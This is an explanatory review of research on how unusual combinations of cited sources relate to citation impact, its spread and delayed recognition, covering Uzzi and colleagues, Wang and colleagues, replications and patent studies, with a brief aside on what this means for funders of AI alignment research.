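# Unusual combinations of knowledge and the variable impact of novel research

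## What does it mean for research to combine knowledge in an unusual way?

Research combines knowledge in an unusual way when it joins findings, methods or ideas that other researchers seldom use together. For example, a pharmacologist might explain an epilepsy drug using results about how cells switch genes off, rather than compare two epilepsy drugs in a standard trial. Most work on unusual combinations comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and from the economics of innovation. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) searched 17.9 million papers and found that those most likely to become highly cited added a few unusual pairings of sources to otherwise very familiar material. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that papers with new pairings have less predictable impact and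 take longer to win recognition. Both studies draw on a theory of where new ideas come from.

### The recombination theory

The theory predates the data. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, the economist Schumpeter (1934) described production as combining materials and forces, so making a new thing, or making an old thing by a new method, meant combining them differently. He listed five cases: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new organisation of an industry. He reserved the phrase "new combinations" for changes that small steps could never reach, and wrote that adding any number of mail coaches would not produce a railway. He was writing about business, and he noted that a new method of production need not rest on a scientific discovery. Later writers applied the idea to science.

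In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press, all of which already existed.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth on this idea, comparing the production of ideas to a research station that breeds better plants by crossing existing varieties. Each successful cross joins the stock and can itself be crossed. A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which grows much faster than n does. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay explaining the model, starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of the pairs are good, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The stock of 149 then contains 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more. A few rounds later there are 153 million untried pairs.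 At an assumed $1 million per test, the entire output of the United States in 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests.

Weitzman therefore concludes that growth is limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to develop them into usable form. The lesson for science is that rarity alone does not make a combination valuable, because unusual combinations are easy to find and most are worthless (the essay's example is chicken ice cream).

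Almost anything looks like a combination of earlier things if described loosely enough, so the theory is testable only once someone specifies what the parts are and which pairings count as rare. Wang and colleagues, who adopt the theory, concede that breakthroughs can also come from a new observation, a new instrument or the discovery of a new species, and that many come from a long run of small advances that follow one novel idea.

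### Exploring and exploiting

People need encouragement to try unusual combinations, even though some of them are very successful. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gives the standard explanation. It divides an organisation's activity into exploitation, or refining and using what already works, and exploration, or searching, experimenting and taking risks. The two compete for the same money and time. The benefits of exploration are less certain, come later, and often go to somebody other than the people who did it. Exploitation brings quick, clear feedback, so an organisation gets better at what it already does. That improvement makes doing more of the same attractive, so the organisation can end up very good at an inferior activity.

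March illustrated part of this with a simulation. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with two possible values. Fifty members of an organisation hold beliefs about these facts, and the organisation keeps a "code" of received opinion. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code gradually changes to match the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone agrees, though not necessarily on the truth. The organisation ended with the most knowledge when the code changed quickly and the members learned slowly, because slow learners kept their dissenting beliefs long enough for the correct ones to enter the code. When members learned quickly, replacing some of them with newcomers also helped. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their knowledge was less redundant. March did not test these results on real laboratories.

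Wang and colleagues define exploitation in research as using known pieces of knowledge in well-understood ways, and exploration as using them in new ways. An unusual combination is therefore one kind of exploration.

### What references and citations record

Bibliometricians can't observe millions of scientists having ideas, so they use a paper's reference list as a proxy for the knowledge it combines. Uzzi and colleagues treat each journal as a body of knowledge and examine which pairs of journals are cited together in a reference list.

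Wang and colleagues give the example of valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. For a long time nobody knew how it worked. In 2001 Peter Klein and colleagues connected what pharmacologists knew about the drug with separate research on histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps keep genes switched off, and showed that the drug blocks the enzyme. Their paper cites 42 indexed journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of those pairs had not appeared together in any earlier paper going back to 1980.

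Reference lists are a noisy trace of the knowledge a paper combines. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) reports a 1975 estimate by Moravcsik and Murugesan that a third of references are redundant and 40 per cent perfunctory. Some authors copy references from other people's lists without reading the works, a habit that *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) discusses as heuristic citation. But *What Do Citation Counts Measure* (2019), a review of studies of citing behaviour, includes a study of 32 French chemists in which only 20 of 1,410 references were purely social. So a reference usually has something to do with the paper's content, even if the author relied on it only slightly. A reference list cannot show knowledge that was never published, such as a technique that a team member brought from a previous job.

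A work's citation count is the number of later papers that list it among their references, whatever their reason for citing it. The most cited work in *The top 100 papers*, a 2014 feature in Nature, was a 1951 paper on a method for measuring protein in a solution, with more than 305,000 citations. Its lead author, Oliver Lowry, had written in 1977, "I really know it is not a great paper". Methods papers are cited often because researchers use the citations to tell readers what kind of work they are doing. Some of these researchers may never have opened the original. The physicist Kieron Burke suspects this of those who cite a hugely popular paper of his own, according to *Science's golden oldies* (Van Noorden, 2025). Einstein's special theory of relativity, by contrast, is so familiar that researchers no longer bother to cite it.

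Citations are also very unequally distributed. Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2016), in *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*, examined nearly three million articles. Of those published in 1990, the most-cited tenth received 57.6 per cent of citations and the bottom half less than 10 per cent. For articles from 2010, the top tenth's share was just under half, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the later articles had much less time to collect citations. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, also find that concentration is falling, mainly because fewer articles go uncited.

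Citation counts are skewed, so the average is a poor guide to the typical paper. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference, reports an average of 6.5 citations and a median (the count for the middle paper when all are ranked by citations) of 2. More than three quarters of the papers fall below the average, and the most cited 1 per cent received 27 per cent of the citations.

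### Average, spread and tail

A study's claim that unusual papers "do better" may mean any of three things. In this invented example, there are four groups of ten papers each, and a hit is any paper with 50 or more citations. The standard deviation measures how far papers' citation counts typically are from their group's average.

| Group | Citations of the ten papers | Average | Standard deviation | Hits |
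|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 10 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Raised | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 | 15 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Split | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Long-shot | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 75 | 10 | 21.8 | 1 |

Raised differs from Steady only in its average, because each paper has five more citations. Split has the same average as Steady and a wider spread, but no hits, since its papers do either moderately well or badly. Long-shot also has the same average as Steady, so comparing averages would not distinguish the two, but it has a fatter upper tail. It contains the only hit in the table, while its other nine papers do worse than the average Steady paper.

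In real data, groups with higher averages tend to have larger standard deviations because the numbers are bigger, so researchers often look at dispersion, which is spread relative to the average. Steady and Raised have the same standard deviation, but it is 24 per cent of Steady's average and 16 per cent of Raised's. Researchers usually count a paper as a hit if it is in the top 1, 5 or 10 per cent by citations, depending on the study.

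The three measures do not always rise together. Wang and colleagues describe a 2001 study of patents by Lee Fleming, in which unfamiliar combinations of technologies went with fewer citations on average but a higher variance. They also describe a 2015 study of biochemistry by Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, in which innovative papers had a higher average, a larger standard deviation and more places in the top 1 per cent. Both studies found a wider spread, but they differ on whether the average was higher or lower.

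Which measure matters depends on the goal. March modelled a case in which an organisation competes with N others to come first, and each one's performance is a random draw from the same bell curve. Its chance of coming first is 1/(N + 1). If there is only one rival, raising its own average improves that chance, and widening its spread makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, spread matters more, and in the limit the average is irrelevant. For distributions of other shapes, the right-hand tail increasingly determines who comes first as rivals are added.

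The invented papers show why. A paper drawn at random from Long-shot has more citations than one drawn at random from Steady only 12 times in 100. But against 100 papers drawn from Steady, the Long-shot paper has the most citations one time in ten, when it is the paper with 75 citations. A Steady paper in its place would have the most about one time in a hundred.

### Novelty, interdisciplinarity, impact and disruption

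These studies define a paper's novelty by how rarely earlier authors had combined the same sources. Novelty in this sense is fixed on the day of publication, so the valproic acid paper would have been just as novel if nobody had ever cited it.

Interdisciplinarity concerns how many fields a piece of work draws on and how far apart they are. In the 1980s, for example, the biologist Joe Felsenstein combined statistics with evolutionary biology by applying the bootstrap to evolutionary trees. The bootstrap is a statistical method that re-samples a data set many times to see how far a result can be trusted. Combining fields is not necessarily novel, however, because researchers often combine some fields. Uzzi and colleagues found that in the 1990s only 40.1 per cent of journal pairs from different disciplines appeared together less often than chance would predict.

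Impact means how much later research uses a paper, usually measured by citations. This differs from importance. The paper on Lowry's protein method is the most cited in Nature's list, but few people would call the method the most important discovery of the twentieth century.

Disruption is a narrower idea, in which later authors cite a paper and stop citing the sources it built on. The usual disruption score is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite the references but not the work. The score runs from −1 to 1. If F is 60 and B and R are each 20, it is 0.4. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) treats this score as a measure of impact, not of novelty.

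James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix illustrates disruption, whatever its exact score. It rejected a three-stranded model of DNA that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had just published, and a biologist who cites the double helix has little reason to cite the model it replaced. The paper fell far short of Nature's list of the 100 most-cited papers. There is some evidence that impact and disruption also come from different inputs. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) reports that disruption is most likely when most of a paper's references, not just a few, form unusual pairs.

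### Why funders of AI alignment might care

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It includes work on how to train systems towards those goals and how to check whether the training succeeded.

A funder of alignment research might reasonably care more about its best result than its average one. A method that worked could be copied across many systems at little extra cost, whereas ten competent papers might leave the main difficulty unsolved. On March's argument, the right-hand tail then deserves most of the attention. But March's argument also implies that variability hurts when the aim is to avoid finishing last, and a training method that passes its tests and then fails in use would be a very bad result in the left-hand tail. The studies also define a hit by citations, whereas a funder of alignment research wants methods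 that work. Lowry's remark about his own paper suggests that the two are only loosely related.

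## Are papers with unusual combinations of references more likely to become hits?

Papers with some unusual pairs of journals in their reference lists become hits more often than similar papers without them, and the hit rate is highest when the rest of the list is very conventional. Uzzi and colleagues found this using every research article from 1950 to 2000 in the Web of Science, a database that records each article's references. The articles came from 15,613 journals, which can form about 122 million pairs.

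### Scoring a pair of journals

A raw count of how often two journals appear together is misleading, because authors in every field cite a journal like Nature, and it turns up beside almost everything. Uzzi and colleagues instead compared each count with the count that chance would produce. Their method has five steps:

1. Take one paper's reference list and form every possible pair of references.
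2. Replace each reference with the journal that published it, so that a pair of papers becomes a pair of journals.
3. Do this for every paper from the same year and count how often each journal pair occurs. This is the observed frequency.
4. Reshuffle all the citations at random and count the journal pairs again. Repeat until there are ten reshuffled versions of the database.
5. For each journal pair, compute z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation. The expected frequency is the average count across the ten reshuffled versions, and the standard deviation measures how much the count varied among them.

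A score above zero means that authors cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, and a score below zero means that the combination is atypical.

In step 4, a program reshuffles the citations by repeatedly picking two that link the same two years, for example two from 1995 papers to 1985 papers, and swapping their targets. After enough swaps among the 302 million citations, a paper's references no longer have anything to do with its subject. But each paper still has the same number of references, of the same ages, and each cited paper still receives the same number of citations in the same years. Heavily cited journals therefore stay heavily cited in this null model, so the z-score accounts for how often a journal is cited.

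### A worked example

*How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to a 1995 paper on tropical cyclones over the South China Sea. The cyclone paper has 22 references, 10 of them to articles in the database. The method ignores the other 12, as it does all books. The 10 references make 45 pairs. The table gives the scores for nine of the journal pairs, two of which occur twice because the cyclone paper cites two articles from *Monthly Weather Review*.

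| Journal pair | Times in this paper | Observed in 1995 | Expected by chance | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly Weather Review – Monthly Weather Review | 1 | 28,685 | 69.0 | 3,252.7 |
| International Journal of Climatology – International Journal of Climatology | 1 | 402 | 0.1 | 1,339.7 |
| Nature – Journal of Climate | 1 | 2,720 | 1,392.0 | 47.3 |
| Geographical Analysis – Journal of Climate | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
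| New Zealand Journal of Geology and Geophysics – Journal of Climate | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Nature – Australian Meteorological Magazine | 1 | 89 | 95.5 | −0.9 |
| Geographical Analysis – Monthly Weather Review | 2 | 2 | 6.2 | −1.4 |
| Nature – Geographical Analysis | 1 | 30 | 138.9 | −8.8 |
| Nature – Monthly Weather Review | 2 | 2,226 | 3,779.3 | −24.6 |

Nature is paired with the Journal of Climate about as often as with Monthly Weather Review (2,720 and 2,226 times). But the expected numbers by chance were 1,392 for the Journal of Climate and 3,779 for Monthly Weather Review, with standard deviations of about 28 and 63. The Journal of Climate pairing therefore scores (2,720 − 1,392)/28, or about 47, and the Monthly Weather Review pairing scores (2,226 − 3,779)/63, or about −25.

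Very high scores are imprecise. The score of 1,339.7 for pairs of articles from the International Journal of Climatology depends on a single chance event, because two articles from the journal came up together only once in ten reshuffles (an expected frequency of 0.1). It is safer to conclude that such pairs occur far more often than expected by chance than to rely on the exact score.

The example also shows that the score can differ greatly from an ordinary idea of novelty. The most unusual pair in the table joins two papers on nearly the same subject. The Nature article is about the formation of cyclones in the western Pacific and its link to the Southern Oscillation, a climate pattern connected with El Niño, and one of the two Monthly Weather Review articles is about cyclones in the northwest Pacific and the same oscillation. The reference furthest from the others in subject is an article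 on transport networks from Geographical Analysis, but its pairings with Monthly Weather Review score only −1.4, because so few were expected by chance that the actual count could not be much lower. General journals cause this mismatch often enough to matter. In a replication by Boyack and Klavans that *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) describes, Nature, Science and PNAS accounted for 9.4 per cent of all atypical combinations.

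The scores make more sense across the whole database. Uzzi and colleagues found that in 1995, pairs of journals from the same field scored 66 on average, compared with 5 for pairs from different fields. Individual cross-field pairs vary widely. For example, Human Genetics and Nucleic Acids Research score 3,386, whereas the New England Journal of Medicine and Brain Research score −121.

### From pairs to papers

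Uzzi and colleagues reduce each paper's set of scores to two numbers. The median, or middle score, measures how ordinary most of the paper's pairs are. The 10th percentile, the score that separates the lowest tenth from the rest, measures how unusual its most unusual pairs are. A paper has high tail novelty if its 10th-percentile score is below zero. The cyclone paper qualifies because at least six of its 45 pairs, more than a tenth, score below zero.

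One or a few unusual references can be enough to give a paper high tail novelty. In a list of n references, each reference appears in n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/n. One reference in a list of ten therefore accounts for a fifth of the pairs, and if those pairs all score below zero, that reference alone gives the paper high tail novelty. In a list of 40, it would take three such references.

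The test for conventionality is much stricter. A paper has high median conventionality if its median score is in the top half of all papers' medians, which in the 1990s meant above 99.5. Nature and the Journal of Climate appeared together about twice as often as chance predicts, but that pair scored only 47. Only 2.67 per cent of papers in the 1990s had a median below zero. So almost every paper in the "low" half is still conventional compared with chance, and the study has few examples of papers in which most combinations are unusual.

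### The four hit rates

The two measures sort papers into four groups. Uzzi and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if its citations over the eight years after publication put it in the top 5 per cent of papers from all fields. The table gives their results for 1990 to 2000. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Group | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|
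| High conventionality, high tail novelty | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
| High conventionality, low tail novelty | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
| Low conventionality, high tail novelty | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Low conventionality, low tail novelty | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

Papers that are high on both measures have the highest hit rate, nearly twice the average and more than four times the rate for papers that are low on both. Even so, 91 in 100 of them are not hits. Of every 10,000 papers, 670 are in this group and produce 61 hits, while the other 9,330 produce about 442. Someone who backed only this group would therefore miss 88 per cent of the hits. Half of all hits come from conventional papers with no unusual tail.

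Papers with high tail novelty but low conventionality become hits only slightly more often than average (5.33% versus 5%), and slightly less often than conventional papers without high tail novelty.

The four rates also show that papers with both high tail novelty and high conventionality do best because the two advantages add together, with no extra effect from combining them. High tail novelty goes with 3.29 more hits per 100 among highly conventional papers and 3.28 more among less conventional ones. High conventionality goes with about 3.8 more hits per 100 whether or not the paper has an unusual tail. Uzzi and colleagues present novelty and conventionality as complementary. These figures show that one need not come at the other's expense, but they provide no evidence that novelty works better in highly conventional papers.

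### How much conventionality is best

Dividing papers into only two levels of conventionality hides differences within each level, so Uzzi and colleagues also sorted them into 11 equal bands. They split each band by number of authors (one, two, or three or more), which made 33 sets. Within each set, they estimated the probability of a hit using logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and allowed for differences among 243 subfields.

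Papers with high tail novelty were more likely to be hits in all 33 sets. The probability of a hit also rose with conventionality, peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles, and then fell. The peak was in the same place for papers with and without high tail novelty, and for every number of authors. A paper at the peak is more conventional than roughly nine papers in ten, but it can have a tenth of its pairs below zero.

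The results hold in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, and whether a hit is defined as the top 1 or the top 10 per cent of papers. They also hold when Uzzi and colleagues control for the number of references. This control matters because a longer list has more chances to include an unusual pair.

The result does depend on the percentile used to measure tail novelty. A higher percentile requires a paper to have a larger share of unusual pairs to count as novel. Uzzi and colleagues found that novelty was still associated with more hits at the 1st, 5th and 20th percentiles, but the link disappeared past the 30th. The advantage therefore appears only when a modest share of unusual pairs is enough for a paper to qualify.

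### Differences between fields

Ranking papers from every field together favours fields whose authors cite heavily, so Uzzi and colleagues repeated the comparison within each subfield, defining a hit as a paper in the top 5 per cent of its subfield. Papers high on both measures had the highest hit rate in 64.4 per cent of subfields, the highest or second highest in 86.3 per cent, and the lowest in 10.1 per cent.

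Novelty looks better in this comparison than in the pooled one. Papers with high tail novelty and low conventionality came first in 20.3 per cent of subfields, against 9.7 per cent for papers with high conventionality and low tail novelty, which were slightly ahead in the pooled figures. Some of the conventional papers' pooled advantage may come from being in fields that are both conventional by this measure and heavily cited.

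Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that geography is an exception, where mixing novel and conventional combinations does not produce high-impact work, but their evidence is thin. They show that geography's most cited papers receive fewer citations than those in physics or economics, and that geography is less conventional. Half of its papers from 1980 to 2000 have a median score above 36, while in physics and economics half are above 145. These differences between fields cannot show whether geographers who mix the two kinds of combination do better than other geographers.

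### Teams

Papers with more authors are more likely to contain unusual pairs. Uzzi and colleagues found high tail novelty in 36.1 per cent of papers by one author, 39.8 per cent of papers by two, and 49.7 per cent of papers by three or more. Median conventionality barely differed between the groups, so teams added unusual pairs without giving up the ordinary ones.

In *A New Method for Identifying Recombinations of Existing Knowledge*, Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues find that a team's paper was nearly twice as likely to be a hit as a single author's when both had high tail novelty and were at the 90th percentile of conventionality. This may be because a team can draw on specialists in different literatures. But teams may also have more money, larger projects and more colleagues to cite them, and the regressions don't separate these advantages from the benefit of combined expertise.

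### Why the mix might do well

Uzzi and colleagues suggest that readers find new ideas hard to absorb, so it helps to present them in familiar terms. Newton's recently developed calculus helped him find his laws of gravitation, but he presented them using accepted geometry. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds, which his readers already understood.

Uzzi and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that conventional papers benefit from being in the mainstream of current research. A paper that cites the same work as others in a busy area has many potential readers who are writing papers of their own. If so, a high median score partly measures the size of the audience. The study tested neither explanation.

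Their data also cannot show that unusual references cause success. A researcher who reads widely and has an important result may both cite more widely and attract more citations. The regressions compare papers within a field but do not control for the researcher's ability or the result's importance. Adding an unrelated reference to an ordinary paper would raise its tail novelty but presumably would not bring it more citations.

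A hit does not usually make its unusual pairing standard practice, at least at the level of journals. If unusual pairs mattered because they opened new areas of research, other authors might be expected to adopt them more widely. But when Mukherjee and colleagues followed the unusual journal pairs in the top 5 per cent of papers from 1980, they found that the pairs were, on average, still unusual in 2000. The spread around that average had grown, as some pairs had become conventional and others had hardly been used again.

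### The replication

Researchers still use the z-score. For example, *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) measures the novelty of a team's papers with the 10th-percentile score. The largest check on the original findings is *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025), which rebuilt the method using a different database, the Microsoft Academic Graph, and classified almost 38 million papers from 1950 to 2019.

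For the 1990s, the four groups were almost the same size as in the original study, and papers high on both measures again had the highest hit rate. But that rate was 7.85 per 100 papers instead of 9.11, so their advantage over the average of 5 was about 30% smaller. Ke and colleagues suggest that the larger database may contain a different set of highly cited papers, which are less likely to combine conventionality with an unusual tail.

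The two databases cover much of the same literature, so the agreement for the 1990s mostly shows that the result doesn't depend on one database or one team's programming. The 2000s are a better test, because the original study stopped in 2000. The mixed papers had the best hit rate in every decade from the 1950s, including the 2000s. But their hit rate fell from 9.08 per 100 in the 1960s to 7.37 in the 2000s, which reduced their excess over the average by about 40 per cent. Ke and colleagues suggest that links to canonical work may now count for more in becoming highly cited.

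The mix is unlikely to have lost value because researchers stopped attempting it. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that novelty fell with each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, although z-scores also tend to rise as a database grows, which could account for part of the change. In later data from Ke and colleagues, covering papers whose authors' countries are known, the share with high tail novelty was 36 per cent in both the 1990s and the 2000s, then rose to 39 per cent in the 2010s. The share that also had high conventionality rose from 7.1 per cent in the 1990s to 8.6 per cent in the 2010s.

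Countries that produce more than their share of novel papers don't always produce more than their share of papers with the successful mix. From 1990 to 2019, Brazil's share of papers with high tail novelty was 9 per cent larger than its share of all papers, but its share of papers high on both measures was 27 per cent smaller. China's share of these mixed papers was 31 per cent larger than its share of all papers, the largest excess among the 38 countries and regions compared.

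The mix is also much more common in some disciplines than in others, accounting for 15 per cent of chemistry papers in the 2010s but less than 1 per cent of sociology papers. Ke and colleagues ranked papers from all disciplines together when they calculated hit rates, so their replication supports the pooled result but did not test the original study's comparisons within fields.

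## Is novel work riskier, and is it recognised later?

Wang and colleagues studied 661,643 research articles from 2001 and found that the impact of highly novel papers is only modestly less predictable than that of other papers, but is recognised later. Highly novel papers are less likely than others to be among the most cited in their field in the first two years, but more likely to be over 15 years.

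### Scoring first-time pairs

Uzzi and colleagues could score a pair of journals as unusual even if thousands of papers had already cited the two together. Wang and colleagues counted only pairs that no earlier paper in their data had cited together.

They give more weight to pairs that look harder to make. Two journals that have never appeared together may still keep the same company, because authors cite both alongside the same third journals. For each journal, the study therefore lists how often authors cited it with every other journal in the previous three years. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 if they are proportional to each other and 0 if the journals have no partners in common. A paper's score adds up the dissimilarities:

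novelty = Σ (1 − cosine similarity), summed over the paper's first-time pairs

A paper with no first-time pairs scores zero.

The table scores the nine new pairs, out of 861, in the valproic acid paper from the first section.

| First-time pair | 1 − cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Gene Expression – Journal of Clinical Psychiatry | 0.88 |
| Gene Expression – Neuropsychopharmacology | 0.72 |
| Gene Expression – Annals of Pharmacotherapy | 0.78 |
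| Gene Expression – Journal of Physiology and Pharmacology | 0.52 |
| Gene Expression – Australian and New Zealand Journal of Psychiatry | 0.94 |
| Gene Expression – Klinische Pädiatrie | 0.70 |
| Klinische Pädiatrie – Neuropsychopharmacology | 0.81 |
| Klinische Pädiatrie – Journal of Physiology and Pharmacology | 0.62 |
| International Immunology – Australian and New Zealand Journal of Psychiatry | 0.94 |

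The 0.88 in the top row is based on the journals that authors cited with both members of the pair. For example, they cited the Journal of Biological Chemistry 497 times with Gene Expression and 332 times with the Journal of Clinical Psychiatry. Multiplying the two counts for each journal, adding the products and dividing by the lengths of the two lists of counts gives a similarity of 0.12, and 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The nine scores add up to 6.89 before rounding, which puts the paper in the top 1 per cent of its field for novelty.

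Six of the nine pairs, and about two thirds of the score, come from the journal Gene Expression. The article cited from that journal supplied the finding about histone deacetylase that Klein's team connected to the drug, so in this case the score identifies the right reference. But the last pair in the table reflects a borrowed laboratory procedure, and the formula weights it the same as any other pair.

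To remove trivial pairs, Wang and colleagues also ignore the least-cited half of journals and count a new pair only if somebody uses it again within three years. The reuse rule weakens the claim that the score depends only on what authors knew at publication. It could also favour successful papers, because their readers may repeat their pairings. The main results held when the team dropped both restrictions.

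About 89 per cent of papers have no first-time pairs. The study calls a paper highly novel if its score is in the top 1 per cent of its field, and moderately novel if it has at least one first-time pair but a lower score. The median number of first-time pairs is seven for highly novel papers and one for moderately novel papers.

### How much riskier?

Wang and colleagues counted citations over 15 years and fitted a model that estimates the average, μ, and the dispersion, α, separately. The variance in this model is μ + αμ². The model controls for field, the number of references, the number of authors and whether the authors worked in different countries.

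The dispersion parameter α was 18 per cent higher for highly novel papers than for papers with no first-time pairs. For papers with more than a handful of citations, the standard deviation relative to the average varies roughly with the square root of α, so this relative spread was only about 8 per cent wider. Highly novel papers also averaged 16 per cent more citations. Moderately novel papers averaged 3 per cent more, with no measurable difference in dispersion, so a single new pair does not seem to make a paper riskier.

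More successes alone could produce a wider spread, so the study divided each field's papers into the most-cited tenth, the least-cited tenth and the 80 per cent between them. Highly novel papers had 18 per cent higher odds of being in the top tenth rather than the middle group, and 15 per cent higher odds of being in the bottom tenth.

The difference between odds and probabilities matters to anyone deciding what to fund. Suppose that 1,000 non-novel papers divide into 100 at the top, 800 in the middle and 100 at the bottom. The estimates imply that 1,000 otherwise similar but highly novel papers would divide into about 114, 775 and 111. The highly novel group would therefore have about 25 fewer papers in the middle, 14 more at the top and 11 more at the bottom.

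The evidence that novel papers fail more often is weaker than the evidence that they succeed more often. Based on the standard errors, their odds of landing in the bottom tenth by citations could plausibly be 3 to 28 per cent higher, compared with 12 to 24 per cent higher for the top tenth. The analysis excluded fields in which more than a tenth of papers had no citations, because the least-cited tenth can't be identified when so many papers tie at zero.

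The gap is larger at the very top. Highly novel papers had 57 per cent higher odds of being in the top 1 per cent of their field. Among non-novel papers, 0.90 per cent reached that level, so the higher odds imply a rate of 1.4 per cent for highly novel papers, or 14 in 1,000 instead of 9.

Before adjustment, 3.14 per cent of highly novel papers were hits, over three times the rate for non-novel papers. Much of that gap is related to other factors the regression controls for, such as the number of references. Doubling the number of references is associated with 2.3 times the odds of a hit, a larger difference than for being highly novel.

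The estimated size of the advantage also changed somewhat between versions of the study. An earlier version, which the three economists summarised for the policy site VoxEU, reported a 40 per cent increase in the odds over 14 years, and the published version reports a 52 per cent increase over the same period.

Most hits are still not novel by this measure. The raw hit rates and group sizes imply that papers with no first-time pairs made up about 81 per cent of the top 1 per cent, and highly novel papers about 3 per cent.

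### The delay

Wang and colleagues repeated the top 1 per cent comparison with 15 citation windows, from one year to 15. The one-year window covers only 2001 itself, so a paper published in December had about a month to collect citations. They also split citations into home citations, from papers that share at least one subject category with the cited paper, and foreign citations, from papers that share none.

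The table shows how much higher or lower the odds of a top 1 per cent hit were for highly novel papers than for comparable non-novel ones. Differences in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Citation window | All citations | Home field only | Foreign fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −27% | −34% | (−13%) |
| 2 years | −25% | −40% | (+7%) |
| 3 years | (−3%) | −30% | +40% |
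| 4 years | +15% | −18% | +48% |
| 7 years | +28% | (−12%) | +77% |
| 10 years | +43% | (−1%) | +88% |
| 15 years | +57% | (+1%) | +95% |

Two years after publication, highly novel papers appear to be at a disadvantage. From the fourth year they have an advantage, which keeps growing through the end of the data. Moderately novel papers lag behind in windows of up to four years and have a clear advantage only from the ninth year.

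The success of highly novel papers comes from outside their home field. Within the home field, they start well behind non-novel papers and eventually catch up, but never pull ahead. In foreign fields, they lead from the third year. The foreign measure ranks a paper against others in its own field by how many outside citations it attracts, so a paper can rank highly without being prominent in any other field. But highly novel papers also did better on a stricter measure. They were more likely than non-novel papers to be among the top 1 per cent in at least one foreign subfield, ranked against all the papers that the subfield cites.

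Some of the delay in recognition occurs because knowledge takes time to reach other fields. Papers of every kind receive fewer citations from other fields than from their own for the first seven years, and more afterwards, so work that depends on readers in other fields will be slow to join the most cited papers. This cannot explain all of the delay, because highly novel papers also improve relative to other papers when citations from their own field and from other fields are counted separately.

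Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 17 per cent lower than those of comparable papers, which might also slow their recognition. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent papers receive in a year. But the early deficit is largest in prominent journals. In journals in the top tenth by impact factor, highly novel papers had about 32 per cent lower odds of being a hit than non-novel papers after two years, and 32 per cent higher odds after 15. In other journals, highly novel papers had no significant deficit even in the first year, and after 15 years their odds were about 2.4 times those of non-novel papers.

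Wang and colleagues point out that a simple difference in quality would not explain both the poor start of novel papers and their later success, since low quality would explain only the first and high quality only the second. They could not measure quality directly, however, and the wider spread in impact could still arise if novel papers included more very good and more very bad ones. It is harder to see how quality alone could produce the delay in recognition.

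They suggest that specialists resist work that departs from the accepted approach, or that such work is harder to absorb and build on. The citation data fit either explanation. The results hold across the natural sciences, medicine and engineering. The wider spread did not hold up in the social sciences, and neither the spread nor the delay held up in the arts and humanities, which the database covers poorly. All the results come from one year of publications.

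### Why the average falls for patents

Lee Fleming found in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (2001) that inventions combining components in new ways were less useful on average, but varied more in usefulness. He treated the technology subclasses that patent offices assign to each patent as its components, and judged how familiar a combination was by how often earlier patents had used it. He measured usefulness by citations from later patents.

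Fleming traces the uncertainty to the way inventors search. An inventor who improves a familiar combination can learn from earlier designs which versions fail, but someone combining unfamiliar components has to discover the failures themselves, so more of their inventions are of little use. A few open up possibilities that nobody would have reached by refining existing designs. Average usefulness falls when these successes are too rare or too small to offset the extra failures.

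Depth of knowledge may matter as well. In *The double-edged sword of recombination*, Kaplan and Vakili describe a view that inventors must search closely within one domain to find openings for a breakthrough. On that view, someone who ranges widely may never know a subject well enough to see what is missing from it.

Fleming expected inventions that reused familiar components to be less variable, but in his data, more reuse went with more variability beyond a certain point.

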